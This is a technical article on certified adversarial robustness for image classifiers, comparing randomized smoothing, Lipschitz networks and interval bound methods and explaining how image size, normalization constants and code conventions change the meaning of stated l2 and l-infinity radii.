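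### Smoothing against ℓ∞ methods at 2/255

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this conversion to compare smoothing with methods built for the ℓ∞ norm. Their training method searches for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier, then trains the base network on noisy copies of the perturbed images. Of the CIFAR-10 networks they trained, they chose the one with the highest certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 and reported that accuracy as certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

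| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Salman and colleagues | 86.2% | 68.2% |
| Smoothing, Carmon and colleagues | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 64.1% | 63.6% |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 70.2% | 50.0% |

(The original table credits the third and fourth rows to the earlier paper by Wong and Kolter, but the figures are those of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*.)

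The result is surprising because the conversion puts smoothing at a large disadvantage. The smoothed classifier had to withstand every perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.435, including a change of 110 grey levels in a single value, while its competitors had to withstand changes of at most 2 levels in any value. Its certified accuracy was still higher than theirs, and higher even than the 64.41% of the MTL-IBP network in Mao and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, which was trained specifically for this ℓ∞ radius.

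The comparison is sound as a statement about which perturbations the classifier withstands, but it has weaknesses as a comparison of methods. The smoothing certificates are probabilistic and take a lot of computation, whereas the other methods give certainty for a single network evaluated once. Salman and colleagues also chose the network by its certified accuracy at the same radius they reported.

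Extra training data may matter more than either. Salman and colleagues first trained some of their networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, or added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data. Without such data, their best certified accuracies are 73% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, and linear interpolation gives an estimate of about 62% at 0.435. With both kinds of extra data, the estimate is about 68%, close to the reported 68.2%, so that figure probably comes from a network trained with extra data. On CIFAR-10 alone, smoothing would have beaten Wong and colleagues' single network but not their cascade. Carmon and colleagues also used the unlabelled images, so the lead over them is fairer.

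This kind of comparison can be informative only when the converted method wins, because it has then passed a harder test than its rivals. If it loses, the reason may be that the conversion removed most of its certificate. For example, converting MTL-IBP's certificates to the ℓ2 norm would give it a radius of only 2/255 and make it look almost useless, whatever its actual ℓ2 robustness.

For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues converted an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 into an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and reported a certified accuracy of 38.2%, against 28.6% for Cohen and colleagues' method. At a resolution of 224 × 224, an image has 150,528 values, so covering an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, and 1.5 covers only 0.986/255. The effect on the percentages must be tiny, but because the radius was rounded down, an 8-bit image in which every value has changed by one level lies just outside the certified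 ball. On CIFAR-10, the exact value of 0.4347 is rounded up to 0.435, which is safe.

### Lipschitz networks and the multiples of 36/255

Researchers who build Lipschitz networks took up 36/255 and have kept it. They work mainly in the ℓ2 norm because it suits their designs. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. An orthogonal matrix changes no lengths at all, so its constant is exactly 1, and a network can stack dozens of such layers without loosening the bound. (A layer that normalizes the pixel values does stretch distances, and the radius has to account for that.)

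Papers in this line of work usually also report the radii 72/255 and 108/255, which are two and three times 36/255. Neither has a separate derivation. Inverting the formula of Wong and colleagues with d = 1,024 gives corresponding ℓ∞ radii of about 4/255 and 6/255. The counterpart of 8/255 would be 144/255, which is not among the usual three. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) compares certified accuracy at the same three radii and at 255/255. The last value equals 1.0 and is not a multiple of 36/255, though the notation makes it look like part of the series.

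Hu and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results for Lipschitz networks and added their own LipNeXt models in January 2026. The first row of the table shows Wong and colleagues' network as the starting point at 36/255, although it is not a Lipschitz network.

| Network | Year | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 2018 | 61.2% | 52.0% | – | – |
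| Cayley Large | 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT-20 | 2022 | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, extra data | 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The extra data in the last row are synthetic images from a diffusion model, and they account for much of the difference from the row above. The 256-million-parameter model reaches 79.2% at 36/255 with them, six points more than without them.

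Brau and colleagues plot one CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary ResNet-56 changes its prediction at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 in pixel space, half of 36/255 (about 0.141). A Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image. This is only one image, but it suggests that an undefended network cannot withstand perturbations of size 36/255 and that better networks can certify larger radii.

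The series also allows a rough comparison with ℓ∞ methods. An ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95/255, just short of the standard 2/255. The certified accuracy of the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt at ℓ∞ 2/255, obtained by conversion, is therefore at most 55.8%, compared with 68.2% for smoothing and 64.41% for MTL-IBP. This does not show that LipNeXt is less robust to ℓ∞ perturbations than MTL-IBP, because, of the two, only LipNeXt's figure is lowered by conversion.

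Papers in this literature also still use the radius 1.58 for MNIST. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a method of training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share. Because all digits are at least 3.24 apart, a certified accuracy near 100% at 1.58 is geometrically possible, so the distances between digits could not have exposed this error.

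### The radii used for smoothing

Papers on randomized smoothing use round decimals instead. Salman and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results from 0.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.25, and ImageNet results from 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. Smoothing produces a separate radius for every image, so one run of the certification procedure gives the certified accuracy at any radius, and a regular grid is a natural way to summarise the curve. (Lipschitz networks also produce a radius per image and could use the same grid.)

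Radii from the two families have the same units, provided that both work in pixel space. Smoothing can be described as a way of building a Lipschitz function. Salman and colleagues proved that applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability of a class gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The gap between two classes' values then changes by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by this rate gives Cohen and colleagues' formula for the radius.

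On one scale, the common CIFAR-10 radii look like this:

| ℓ2 radius | In 255ths | ℓ∞ radius it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | 36 | 0.65/255 | Lipschitz networks |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | 1.15/255 | Smoothing |
| 0.282 | 72 | 1.30/255 | Lipschitz networks |
| 0.424 | 108 | 1.95/255 | Lipschitz networks |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.30/255 | Smoothing, RobustBench |
| 1.0 | 255 | 4.60/255 | Smoothing, some Lipschitz networks |

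RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under attack. Its ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is 3.5 times 36/255. A score of 75% on RobustBench is therefore not directly comparable to a certified accuracy of 73% at 36/255, because the radii differ and the first figure is measured under attack while the second is proven.

The lowest radius on the smoothing grid, 0.25, happens to be close to the 62.5/255 (about 0.245) that Wong and colleagues' formula gives for all three channels. If they had counted all three, the smoothing and Lipschitz papers might now share a radius near the bottom of the range. Instead, the only exact overlap is at 1.0, where many Lipschitz papers report no CIFAR-10 results.

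Interpolation suggests that the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt without extra data has a certified accuracy of about 62% at radius 0.25. Salman and colleagues reported 73% for smoothing at the same radius in 2019. When both methods use extra data, the figures are about 72% for the larger LipNeXt and 81% for smoothing. Comparing LipNeXt's 73.2% at 36/255 with the 73% for smoothing would make the methods look equal, but the smoothing figure is for a radius 1.8 times as large.

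Smoothing's real advantage is probably smaller than these eleven or nine points. Salman and colleagues list the best network at each radius, chosen from many with different noise levels and training settings, while Hu and colleagues report one network across all three radii. A user has to pick one network in advance, and with it one noise level, which cannot suit small and large radii equally well. Hu and colleagues add that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is unacceptable where security is critical, and that the cost of sampling has confined most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer. (Salman and colleagues did certify the whole CIFAR-10 test set, but only 500 images from ImageNet.)

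### How image size changes an ℓ2 radius

An ℓ∞ radius limits each value separately, so 2/255 allows the same change per value at any resolution. An ℓ2 radius limits the combined change across all values, so a uniform change must be smaller per value in a larger image. The last column of the table gives the change per value if every value changes by the same amount.

| Dataset | Values per image | ℓ2 radius | Change per value, in grey levels |
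|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.58 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 36/255 | 0.65 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 36/255 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 36/255 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.0 | 0.66 |

By this measure, 36/255 is seven times weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet inputs are 224 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 inputs are 32. An attacker who changes values by one grey level each can alter 1,296 of them, which is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and less than 1% of those in an ImageNet image.

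The factor of seven also describes how shrinking an image can increase the certified ℓ2 radius. If a classifier shrinks a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 by averaging each 7 × 7 block, then applies a network certified at radius r on the small images, the combined classifier is certified at 7r. This is because the average of 49 values changes by at most one seventh of the ℓ2 length of the change to those values, so a perturbation of length 7r in the large image becomes one of length at most r in the small image. For example, a certified radius of 36/255 on the small images becomes 252/255 on the large ones. The only loss is the detail removed by shrinking. In the ℓ∞ norm, the same step does not increase the certified radius, since averaging values that have each moved by ε can still give a change of ε.

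Cohen and colleagues concede that, for smoothing, certifying a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive on a 224 × 224 image than on a 56 × 56 one. They also point out that a higher-resolution image remains recognisable under stronger noise, so σ can grow with the resolution, and the certified radius grows in proportion. Averaging also explains this, because the mean of 49 independent noise values has one seventh of their standard deviation.

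At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, their method certifies 22% of CIFAR-10 images and 37% of ImageNet images, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10. At 2.0, the figures are 7% and 19%. The ImageNet networks also had far more training images, so resolution may not fully explain the difference, but ImageNet's higher figures would be hard to explain if a radius of 1.0 were equally demanding on both datasets.

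Hu and colleagues report the latest ImageNet results for Lipschitz networks at two radii, 36/255 because it is common for Lipschitz networks and 1.0 because it is common for smoothing. They trained a separate network for each, since the radii are so far apart. Their largest models have two billion parameters. The one trained for 36/255 has a certified accuracy of 41.2% and a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the one trained for 1.0 has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%.

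The first of these figures uses the familiar radius, but the second is closer to the CIFAR-10 task. Multiplying CIFAR-10's 36/255 by the factor of seven gives 252/255, almost exactly 1.0. ImageNet's 36/255 is equivalent to only about 5/255 on a 32 × 32 image, which is too small a radius for a CIFAR-10 result to be impressive. The fall from 73.2% on CIFAR-10 to 41.2% on ImageNet at a nominal 36/255 therefore understates how much certified accuracy drops on the harder dataset, and the fall to 22.4% at 1.0 is a better guide. The two families can also be compared directly on ImageNet at 1.0, where the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 is still well above the Lipschitz result, subject to the same reservations about probabilistic certificates and the computation that sampling requires.

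## How normalization rescales a radius

The radii in the last two sections are in pixel space, but many image classifiers take normalized inputs, where the same change to an image is larger. On CIFAR-10 it is usually about four times as large, and on MNIST a little over three times. These factors happen to be close to the ratio between the two standard radii on each dataset. So if someone applies the larger standard radius in normalized space but reports it as a pixel-space radius, they have tested the network at roughly the smaller one.

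### The conversion rule

Normalization replaces a pixel value x in colour channel c with

z = (x − μ_c) / s_c,

where μ_c is the mean of the channel and s_c its standard deviation. If x changes by δ, the new value is (x + δ − μ_c) / s_c, which differs from the old one by δ/s_c. The mean cancels out, so only the division affects the radius. A pixel-space ℓ∞ radius ε becomes ε/s_c in channel c, and a normalized radius r becomes s_c · r in pixel space.

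Since s_c differs between channels, one radius in pixel space corresponds to three in normalized space. The ℓ∞ ball becomes a box with unequal sides. The ℓ2 ball becomes an ellipsoid, which extends ε/s_c in the directions that belong to channel c. If δ_c stands for the normalized changes in that channel, the ellipsoid contains every perturbation with

Σ_c s_c² · ‖δ_c‖₂² ≤ ε².

When a verifier uses a single radius r in normalized space, the certificate covers a stretched shape in pixel space. The largest ordinary ball inside that shape has radius s_min · r, where s_min is the smallest of the three channel standard deviations. Normalization lengthens a pixel-space perturbation by a factor of at most 1/s_min, so any perturbation of length at most s_min · r has a normalized length of at most r. No larger ball fits, because any longer perturbation confined to the channel with the smallest standard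 deviation falls outside the shape. A guarantee at pixel-space radius ε therefore needs a normalized radius of at least ε/s_min.

The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows the difference between the safe conversion and the exact one. Suppose its inputs are normalized with a mean of 0.5 for both pixels and standard deviations of 0.2 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The image (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0), and the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 becomes 0.6z₁ + z₂ + 0.7. The ℓ∞ radius in normalized space is 0.7 / 1.6 = 0.4375, more than four times the pixel-space radius of 0.1. Multiplying by s_min gives 0.0875, which is safe but slightly too low. Giving each pixel its own normalized radius, 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 for the first and 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 for the second, is exact because the score can then fall by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, which takes it to zero.

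The mean affects clipping. Valid pixel values run from 0 to 1, so valid normalized values run from −μ_c/s_c to (1 − μ_c)/s_c. For MNIST, with a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. A verifier that uses the clipped ball needs these limits as well as the converted radius.

### The standard radii in the wrong units

The table applies the rule to the usual ways of preprocessing colour images. Sets of three numbers are for red, green and blue. The third and fourth columns show how much the image changes, in grey levels, when a radius of 8/255 or 2/255 is applied directly to normalized values. The last column gives the normalized radius that corresponds to a true 8/255.

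| Preprocessing | Standard deviations | "8/255" in grey levels | "2/255" in grey levels | Correct normalized radius for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, over all pixels | 0.2470, 0.2435, 0.2616 | 1.98, 1.95, 2.09 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.127, 0.129, 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, averaged over images | 0.2023, 0.1994, 0.2010 | 1.62, 1.60, 1.61 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.155, 0.157, 0.156 |
| ImageNet | 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 | 1.83, 1.79, 1.80 | 0.46, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.137, 0.140, 0.139 |
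| Scaled to [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.063 |

With the first set of standard deviations, a radius of "8/255" in normalized space is about 2/255 in pixel space. For 8-bit images, it is slightly weaker than a true 2/255, because the box allows a change of one level in red and green and two in blue, whereas a true 2/255 allows two in every channel. A stated radius of 2/255 in normalized space is about half a grey level in pixel space, so the box contains no 8-bit image except the original.

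The last row is for inputs between −1 and 1. *Adapters Strike Back* (2024), a paper on adapting pre-trained vision networks to new tasks, calls this Inception normalization, after the family of networks that uses it, and contrasts it with the more common ImageNet normalization in the row above. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the distance from black to white doubles from 1 to 2, and so does every radius. A stated 8/255 on this scale is 4/255 in pixel space. Confusing the two scales is easier to miss than an error of a factor of four because the result is not another standard radius.

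MNIST has one channel, usually normalized with a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. A thread on the DeepLearning.AI forum, *MNIST mean and std*, gives the code that computes these constants from all the pixels of the training images. A radius of 0.3 in normalized space is 0.3 × 0.3081 = 0.092 in pixel space, just below the smaller standard radius of 0.1. A radius of 0.1 in normalized space is 0.031 in pixel space, or about 8 grey levels instead of 25. Conversely, pixel-space radii of 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.974 and 0.325 in normalized space.

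Normalized units cause no trouble if the paper defines them. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which tests whether compiled versions of a network keep its predictions, reports MNIST radii in normalized units and states that the whole valid pixel range is 3.25 units, which matches 1 / 0.3081. In one experiment, it shifted only the nine pixels in the top-left corner, without clipping, and 87% of the radii exceeded 3.25 with one compiler and 85% with another. Radii above 3.25 are larger than the step from black to white, so no real image could contain such a change. Without the range, a reader could not tell this, or know whether a radius of 1 meant a third of the pixel scale or all of it.

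### How much a mislabelled radius could inflate a result

Current results at the two standard radii for each dataset give a rough idea of the possible inflation. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues list certified accuracies of up to 35.35% at 8/255 and 64.54% at 2/255, a difference of 29 percentage points. On MNIST, the best figures of Mao and colleagues are 93.95% at 0.3 and 98.52% at 0.1. These differ by less than five points, but the verified error at 0.1 is about a quarter of the error at 0.3 (1.48% versus 6.05%).

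These differences are only estimates, mainly because they assume that the mistake affects training and testing alike. In that case the network is a mislabeled 2/255 network, and its expected accuracy is about 64%. If only the test radius was wrong, the gain would be smaller. The network behind the 35.35% has a clean accuracy of 50.98%, so testing it at too small a radius could add at most 15.6 points. Researchers also tune the weight of each loss term and the length of training separately for each radius, and settings chosen for 8/255 would probably not give the best result at 2/255. The converted radii also do not match the standard ones exactly. On MNIST, 0.092 is a little easier than 0.1, which would raise the accuracy slightly.

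Clean accuracy can reveal the mistake on CIFAR-10. The network with 64.54% certified accuracy at 2/255 classifies 79.87% of clean images correctly, while certified networks trained for 8/255 usually classify between 48% and 56% correctly. If a paper reported 80% clean accuracy and 64% certified accuracy at 8/255, the improvement would be so large that other researchers would surely check it. The mistake is much harder to notice on MNIST. The networks behind the two MNIST figures have clean accuracies of 98.56% and 99.16%, so a result with its radius mislabelled as 0.3 could pass for an ordinary advance.

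A radius mislabelled as 2/255 would also be hard to spot, because there are no standard results at half a grey level to compare it with. The certified accuracy would probably be between 64.5% and the 91.27% clean accuracy that Mao and colleagues report for ordinary training of the same architecture. Most values in that range would look like a major advance if reported at 2/255.

### Two sets of CIFAR-10 standard deviations

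The first two rows of the table both describe CIFAR-10 and come from its training images. They are paired with the same means, 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465, but differ in the order of the calculation.

The larger values, near 0.25, are the standard deviations of all the training pixels in each channel. The smaller values, near 0.20, come from computing the standard deviation within each image and averaging over the images. Lightrun's *Standard deviation for transforms.Normalize* reproduces a GitHub discussion of the pytorch-cifar training code in which a user obtained the larger values and asked where the smaller ones came from. Another commenter explained that they are an average across images, and the maintainer replied that a different standard deviation is fine for training. A PyTorch forum thread, *Computing the mean and std of dataset*, includes code that averages this way and an objection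 that the calculation should cover all the pixels of all the images.

Averaging the standard deviations of individual images gives a smaller number because it leaves out differences in brightness between images. Take two images of two pixels each, (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9). The standard deviation within each image is 0.1, so the average is 0.1. Over all four pixels it is 0.316, because the second image is much brighter than the first. CIFAR-10 photographs also vary in overall brightness, though much less than these two images. The blue channel has the largest gap between the two sets, 0.2616 against 0.2010, which suggests that the average amount of blue varies most between photographs.

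Papers describe the two sets in nearly the same words. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the smaller values and calls them the channel-wise standard deviation computed on the training set. *Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) uses the larger ones and calls them dataset statistics. If a paper reports only that it normalized CIFAR-10 with the dataset's mean and standard deviation, without giving the values, the conversion factor is therefore uncertain by 22% in red and green and 30% in blue.

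Either set works for training, since the first layer can learn larger or smaller weights to compensate. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *normalization*, a user questioned the smaller values listed for a CIFAR-10 model and was told that the constants must match those used in training but need not equal the true statistics of the data. For a certified result, the radius must also be converted with the same constants used for normalization.

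Suppose a network normalizes with the smaller set, but someone converts 8/255 to normalized space with the larger one. In the red channel, the normalized radius is then 8/255 divided by 0.2470, and the true pixel-space radius is 8/255 × 0.2023 / 0.2470, or 6.6/255. It is also 6.6/255 in green, and 6.1/255 in blue. Linear interpolation between the accuracies at 2/255 and 8/255 suggests that this mistake would add seven to nine points to the certified accuracy. The actual gain is probably somewhat smaller, because certified accuracy seems to fall more slowly at larger radii. With the two sets swapped, the true radius would be between 9.8/255 and 10.4/255, and the method would look worse than it is.

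Mixing up the constants when normalizing the test images is a different mistake. If a network trained with the larger constants receives images normalized with the smaller ones, the images have 22% to 30% more contrast than they would with the training constants. The network's accuracy may drop, but a certificate calculated with a correctly converted radius is still valid for the classifier as it runs with the wrong constants.

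### Interval bounds

For IBP, one can either pass the verifier a separate radius ε/s_c for each channel or fold the normalization into the first layer and use the pixel-space radius ε. Both treatments are correct and give identical bounds.

Folding works because normalization followed by a linear layer is itself a linear layer. If the first layer computes Wz + b, substituting z = (x − μ)/s gives a layer with weights W′ and bias b′ = b − W′μ, where W′ is W with each column divided by the standard deviation s_c of its channel. IBP gives the outputs of this layer a half-width of |W′|ε. Each entry of |W′| is the corresponding entry of |W| divided by s_c, so this equals |W| multiplied by the per-channel radii ε/s_c.

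Take one first-layer unit that reads a single pixel with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 for red, green and blue. With the larger set of standard deviations and a true radius of 8/255, its half-width is

0.5 × 0.127 + 0.3 × 0.129 + 0.2 × 0.120 = 0.126.

If the verifier uses 8/255 in every normalized channel instead, the half-width is 0.031, a quarter of the correct value, and the error carries through every later layer. The opposite mistake is to convert twice, for instance by dividing ε by s_c and then passing it to a network that already normalizes in its first layer. This makes the true radius about 32/255 instead of 8/255.

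Convolutional layers often pad the edges of the image with zeros. A zero in normalized space is the mean colour in pixel space, not black, so a layer with normalization folded into it must pad with the channel means instead. Keeping normalization as a separate first layer avoids this problem, and any bound-propagation method can handle that layer exactly because it only shifts and scales each value.

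All these formulas assume that μ and s are constants. Some networks instead calculate the mean and standard deviation from each input image, so a perturbation changes them too. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) derives bounds for this case in networks that map one function to another. If every value can change by up to r, the mean can also shift by up to r, so a value's distance from the mean can change by up to 2r. For example, raising one of four values by r and lowering the other three by r moves the mean down by r/2, so the raised value increases by 1.5r relative to the mean. The divisor also changes and needs its own bound. Dividing ε by the standard deviation of the clean image would ignore both effects and could certify images that are not robust.

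### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network's certified radius depends on its margin and its Lipschitz constant, so the correction for normalization goes into the constant. A normalization layer stretches distances by up to 1/s_min. If the network's own constant is 1, adding this layer before it raises the overall constant to 1/s_min. For CIFAR-10, this is 4.11 with the larger set of standard deviations and 5.02 with the smaller.

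The certified pixel-space radius is then

s_min × margin / √2.

Without normalization, a margin of 0.2 is enough to certify a radius of 36/255. With the larger set, the same margin certifies only 0.2435 × 0.141 = 0.034, or 8.8/255. Certifying 36/255 requires a margin of at least 0.82 with the larger set and about 1.00 with the smaller set.

The same factor changes the radius that a given training margin certifies. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) sets a margin parameter of 0.7 in its training loss. A margin of that size certifies a radius of 0.495 if the network receives pixel values directly, but 0.121 if it receives values normalized with the larger set. Copying the parameter from one pipeline to the other would therefore greatly change the radius targeted in training.

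Stretching the inputs also lets the margins grow, so normalization does not make these networks inherently harder to certify. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) makes this argument for the more general case of an encoder with Lipschitz constant L placed before the certified part of the classifier. A radius R at the encoder's output becomes R/L at the input. One can always split the encoder into a multiplication by L and a network with constant 1, so a larger constant neither helps nor hurts. For normalization, L is 1/s_min, so the radius at the input is s_min · R, as before.

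The argument is exact when all the channels have the same standard deviation. When they differ, the formula applies the stretch of the channel with the smallest standard deviation to every channel. With the larger set of CIFAR-10 standard deviations, this can reduce the radius by up to 7%, because 0.2435 is about 7% smaller than 0.2616. With the smaller set, the reduction is at most 1.5%. Dividing all three channels by the same number avoids the loss.

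An error of a factor of four is large compared with the gains from better bounds. On the CIFAR-10 network in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), replacing √2·L with a separate constant for each pair of classes lowers the average constant from 23.43 to 11.26, which roughly doubles the certified radius for a given margin. Leaving out the factor of 1/s_min would make the radius appear about four times as large, with no improvement in the network or the bound.

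### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the radius has the units of the noise, so the noise should be added before normalization. Cohen and colleagues and *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* both use this order. The smoothing guarantee makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so normalization can be part of that classifier, and the formula gives a pixel-space radius directly. The units are therefore the same with either of the two sets of CIFAR-10 constants. Cohen and colleagues used the smaller set for their main CIFAR-10 results.

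If the noise is added after normalization, σ is in normalized units. With the larger set, σ = 0.25 is only 0.061 to 0.065 in pixel space, about 16 grey levels instead of 64. The images are much clearer, so the top class gets a larger share of the votes, but the formula still multiplies by 0.25. The radius of 0.58 in the first section's example would guarantee only 0.2435 × 0.58 = 0.14 in pixel space. If the noise has to be added after normalization, using σ/s_c in each channel still gives the right result, because it is equivalent to adding noise of σ to the pixels.

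Cohen and colleagues departed from their usual order when they compared smoothing with existing networks that expected preprocessed inputs. One comparison used ℓ2 networks by Wong and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 preprocessing divides every channel by 0.225. Cohen and colleagues list the networks' training radii as 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51. Multiplying these by 0.225 gives 9/255, 36/255 and 144/255, so 0.628 is the standard ℓ2 radius of 36/255 in normalized units. The noise in the same comparison, σ = 0.6, is 0.135 in pixel space. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same units, but a radius of 0.5 there is equivalent to only 0.11 in the paper's main results.

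In another comparison, with a network by Zhang and colleagues, the preprocessing only subtracted 0.5 from each CIFAR-10 pixel. Cohen and colleagues warn that these radii are not comparable with those elsewhere in their paper. If the pixels were already on the 0-to-1 scale, the warning is unnecessary, because subtracting a constant does not change the distances between images.

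## How papers and code apply the radius

A paper states a radius, and a program uses it to construct the set of inputs that the proof covers. The program may convert the radius when it normalizes the images, limit the set to valid pixel values, or round the radius. Few papers describe these steps, so a reader often has to look for them in the code or infer them from the results.

### The convex_adversarial code

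The 2018 paper by Wong and colleagues gives radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but never mentions normalizing the images. From the paper alone, either radius could be in pixel space or in normalized space.

The public code convex_adversarial leaves users to convert the radius themselves when they normalize the images. *Provably robust neural networks* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), the guide to an early version, describes the main function, which takes a network, a radius and a batch of images. The function has no argument for a mean or a standard deviation, so it applies the radius in whatever units the images use.

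CIFAR-10 images are normalized before they reach the network. Wong and colleagues divided the pixel values by 0.225 for their ℓ2 networks and converted the radii correctly, as the comparison by Cohen and colleagues in the last section showed. With the same constant, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 becomes 0.0349 and 8/255 becomes 0.139. A user who passed 2/255 and 8/255 without converting them would get certificates for only 0.45 and 1.8 grey levels instead of 2 and 8.

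The evidence for the ℓ∞ networks is less direct, but converting the radius in only half of a paper's experiments would be odd. The results also fit a true radius of 2/255, or 2 grey levels. The best single network certifies 53.9% of images with a clean accuracy of 68.3%, close to the 55.99% and 67.49% that Mao and colleagues later obtained with IBP. One would expect much higher numbers if the radius were only 0.45 grey levels.

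Ecosyste.ms' *locuslab/convex_adversarial issues and pull requests* lists a user's question, "epsilon in CIFAR10", which is still open and has two comments. The title suggests that the CIFAR-10 radius confused at least one person, but it isn't evidence of an error.

The guide also confusingly calls the radius an "l1 radius", although the experiments it reports use the ℓ∞ norm. The name probably comes from the formula for the bound, in which an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contributes ε times an ℓ1 norm. A reader who took the label literally would greatly underestimate the allowed perturbation. On MNIST, an ℓ1 radius of 0.1 would limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes to 0.1, while an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 allows a sum of 78.4.

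### Inferring the units from the results

In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues apply no preprocessing to MNIST, so 0.1 and 0.3 are pixel-space radii, and the mistake that turns 0.3 into 0.092 cannot have happened. They normalize CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet with each dataset's mean and standard deviation, but their description of the preprocessing omits the constants and the space in which the radius applies.

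The results make it very likely that the CIFAR-10 radii are in pixel space too. One network in the benchmark, trained only against attacks, has a clean accuracy of 78.95% and withstands attack on 42.48% of images at 8/255. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a network with almost the same figures, 79.84% and 43.93%, at a radius of 8/255 that is definitely in pixel space. Both robustness figures come from AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. If Mao and colleagues had attacked their network at only about 2/255 in pixel space, it should have withstood attack on far more images. Linear interpolation for the RobustBench network gives about 71% at that radius.

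This check covers only the attack radius, and the certificates could use a different radius. That seems unlikely within a single library, especially since the certified accuracies at 8/255 are all slightly below the accuracies under attack.

Kaulen and colleagues used a different library, CTRAIN. They define the ball as all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the input that the network receives. The ball is therefore in pixel space if the network includes normalization, and in normalized space if normalization happens beforehand. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they found certified accuracies comparable to those in earlier work, including the benchmark of Mao and colleagues. At 2/255, the main improvement they point out is a gain of more than 1% for the SABR method. Failing to convert ε in only one of the two libraries would probably have produced a much larger gap.

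### Errors that researchers have documented

No code or correction shows that any of these papers used a radius in the wrong units, so the inflation calculated in the last section is a risk with no documented example among them. Related mistakes do happen, though, and readers could not detect them from a paper's description.

A CIFAR-10 program from the Apache Software Foundation divides pixel values by 255 and then applies the smaller set of CIFAR-10 constants in a loop over `range(0, 2)`. That range contains only 0 and 1, so the loop normalizes red and green but skips blue. The network can still learn from these images. If someone converted a radius of 8/255 in the usual way, however, the blue channel's radius would be 0.156, which is 40 grey levels on its unnormalized scale. The program is ordinary training code rather than certification code, and the error would make a certified method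 look worse.

Preprocessing has also changed a published ranking. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for ImageNet images with corruptions such as fog, which involves no radius. Croce and colleagues had been enlarging and then cropping these images, although the images were already the right size. When they removed this step in May 2022, the order of the top two entries changed.

Mao and colleagues found two faults in how earlier certified training programs handled batch normalization, a step inside the network that rescales values using statistics from the current batch of images. They say that finding these faults requires a careful reading of the code, which most researchers cannot do for every method. They also ran their own code and an earlier implementation on the same small network, using settings tuned for a larger one. IBP training reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% with their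 code and 81.81% with the earlier implementation. Because differences in code can change certified accuracy by eleven points, a surprisingly high result is a reason to check the radius but does not show that the radius is wrong.

### Clipping

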